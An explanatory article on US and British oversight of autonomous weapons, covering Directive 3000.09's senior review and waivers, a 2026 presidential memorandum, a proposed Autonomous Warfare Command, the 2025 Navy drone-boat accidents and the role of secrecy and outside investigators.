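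In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require anyone to publish it. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver power among the policy's significant loopholes. But the waiver covers only the senior review, and the separate duties to test the weapon and check its legality still apply.

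The review's practical effect is unclear. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The Pentagon may not have been building autonomous weapons, or every candidate may have been exempt.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department, which his administration calls the Department of War, 90 days to issue an updated directive and required a review every year afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December no revised text appeared to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest one outsiders can examine.

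The memorandum keeps commanders and heads of agencies accountable for lawful use. It also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a software supplier from shutting down a fleet of drone boats during a dispute. A supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would also be unable to switch the boats off itself and would have to persuade the Navy to do so.

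Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Pentagon a week later to warn that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked, among other things, whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or transiting their territory. The same question applies to any State whose waters an armed uncrewed vessel passes through.

The definitions are also in dispute. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating rather than replacing them. Even a small change in wording could matter a great deal, because the definitions determine which weapons the three officials see.

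The chain of command may change too. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered work on an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants in place by October 2027. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would set up its own component. The Navy would then have to settle whether an uncrewed vessel on patrol answers to the regional fleet or to the new command, because having two headquarters that both believe they control it could be worse than having one that is slow.

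The new command is still a proposal. The president can create it without a new law, but its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. A Senate bill would authorize a similar command and give it authority over operational testing. That might speed up testing, but it would let the organization that wants the weapons judge whether they work. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon plans to name a candidate for commander by early January 2027, although support in Congress is doubtful.

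### Britain's approach

Britain relies more on general principles. In its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Such involvement could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so a British commander could comply without watching every engagement.

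Britain's Ministry of Defence has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon. This avoids arguments over borderline cases, but without one it is hard to say which weapons should automatically go to senior officials for review. Britain has no public equivalent of the American three-person review.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, including Britain, to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it carries out legal reviews under its own policy. Neither country has to publish the results.

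The American system has stronger written rules, because they name the officials who must agree. Britain is probably better placed to learn from accidents, because its Defence Safety Authority investigates serious ones from outside the services' ordinary chains of command and publishes many of the reports with sensitive parts removed.

### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

In August 2025 Reuters reported that two drone boats had collided the month before during a US Navy test off California. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats.

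Some weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea craft when the craft suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical treatment.

A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The Navy has not published an investigation that would confirm this single anonymous account. If the account is right, testing each supplier's product separately would probably have missed the communication problem.

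The Wall Street Journal reported a third case in November 2025. During an exercise that May, more than a dozen drone boats stopped in the water after software from the defence company Anduril rejected their commands. Sailors had to tow them in, and warned in a report of a risk to life. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development.

Stopping is a common fallback state and is often sensible for one boat in open water, but in a group of fast boats a stopped boat obstructs the others, as the July collision showed. A navy therefore has to test the fallback response for the whole group, and the other boats have to detect when one has stopped.

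After the July accident, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The Navy had also removed the admiral who ran the office that bought the boats, after an inspector general's investigation, but did not publicly link the removal to the accidents.

The senior review would not have prevented any of this. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous, and it allows testing before a weapon is approved for fielding. It addresses the risk that a weapon will hit the wrong target, but the danger in California came from ordinary seamanship. The Navy depends on its test directors and safety staff to handle that danger, and their work is much less visible.

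### What rank adds and secrecy removes

A naval commander can order a sailor to take over, punish a refusal and replace an officer the same day. Officers far above a ship's captain can also be held responsible for an accident. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. After this and other accidents in the region that year, the Navy removed the admiral commanding the Seventh Fleet. People that far above the master rarely lose their jobs after a merchant ship's collision.

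But the same chain offers less protection to the person in command. The SOLAS rule that stops a Company from overruling a master on safety does not apply to warships. A naval officer can object to a dangerous order but must generally obey it if it is lawful. This is unavoidable in war, where accepting risk is part of the job. In a peacetime test, an officer under pressure to show results has no independent right to stop unless the test plan grants one.

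The *McCain* case also shows why outside investigators are useful. The bridge crew became confused while moving control between stations and wrongly believed they had lost steering. The Navy's report concentrated on mistakes aboard the ship. The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures. The agency became involved because the other ship was a merchant vessel. When two Navy drone boats collide in a test, the Navy does not have to show the data to a civilian investigator. The public learned of the July collision because Reuters obtained videos.

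Secrecy makes the weapons review even harder to judge. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Hiding a weapon's weaknesses from an enemy is a good reason for some of this silence, but it doesn't explain all of it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 and has not published, although it is unclassified. The doctrine describes AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", while a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Without the full text, outsiders cannot check whether the two statements are consistent.

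Congress is the most realistic outside check, since its committees can receive classified evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* urges lawmakers to write the revised weapons rules into law once the Pentagon issues them. Lawmakers could also require the Pentagon to publish how many weapons went through senior review each year, how many the officials refused and how many received a waiver, which would reveal very little to an enemy.
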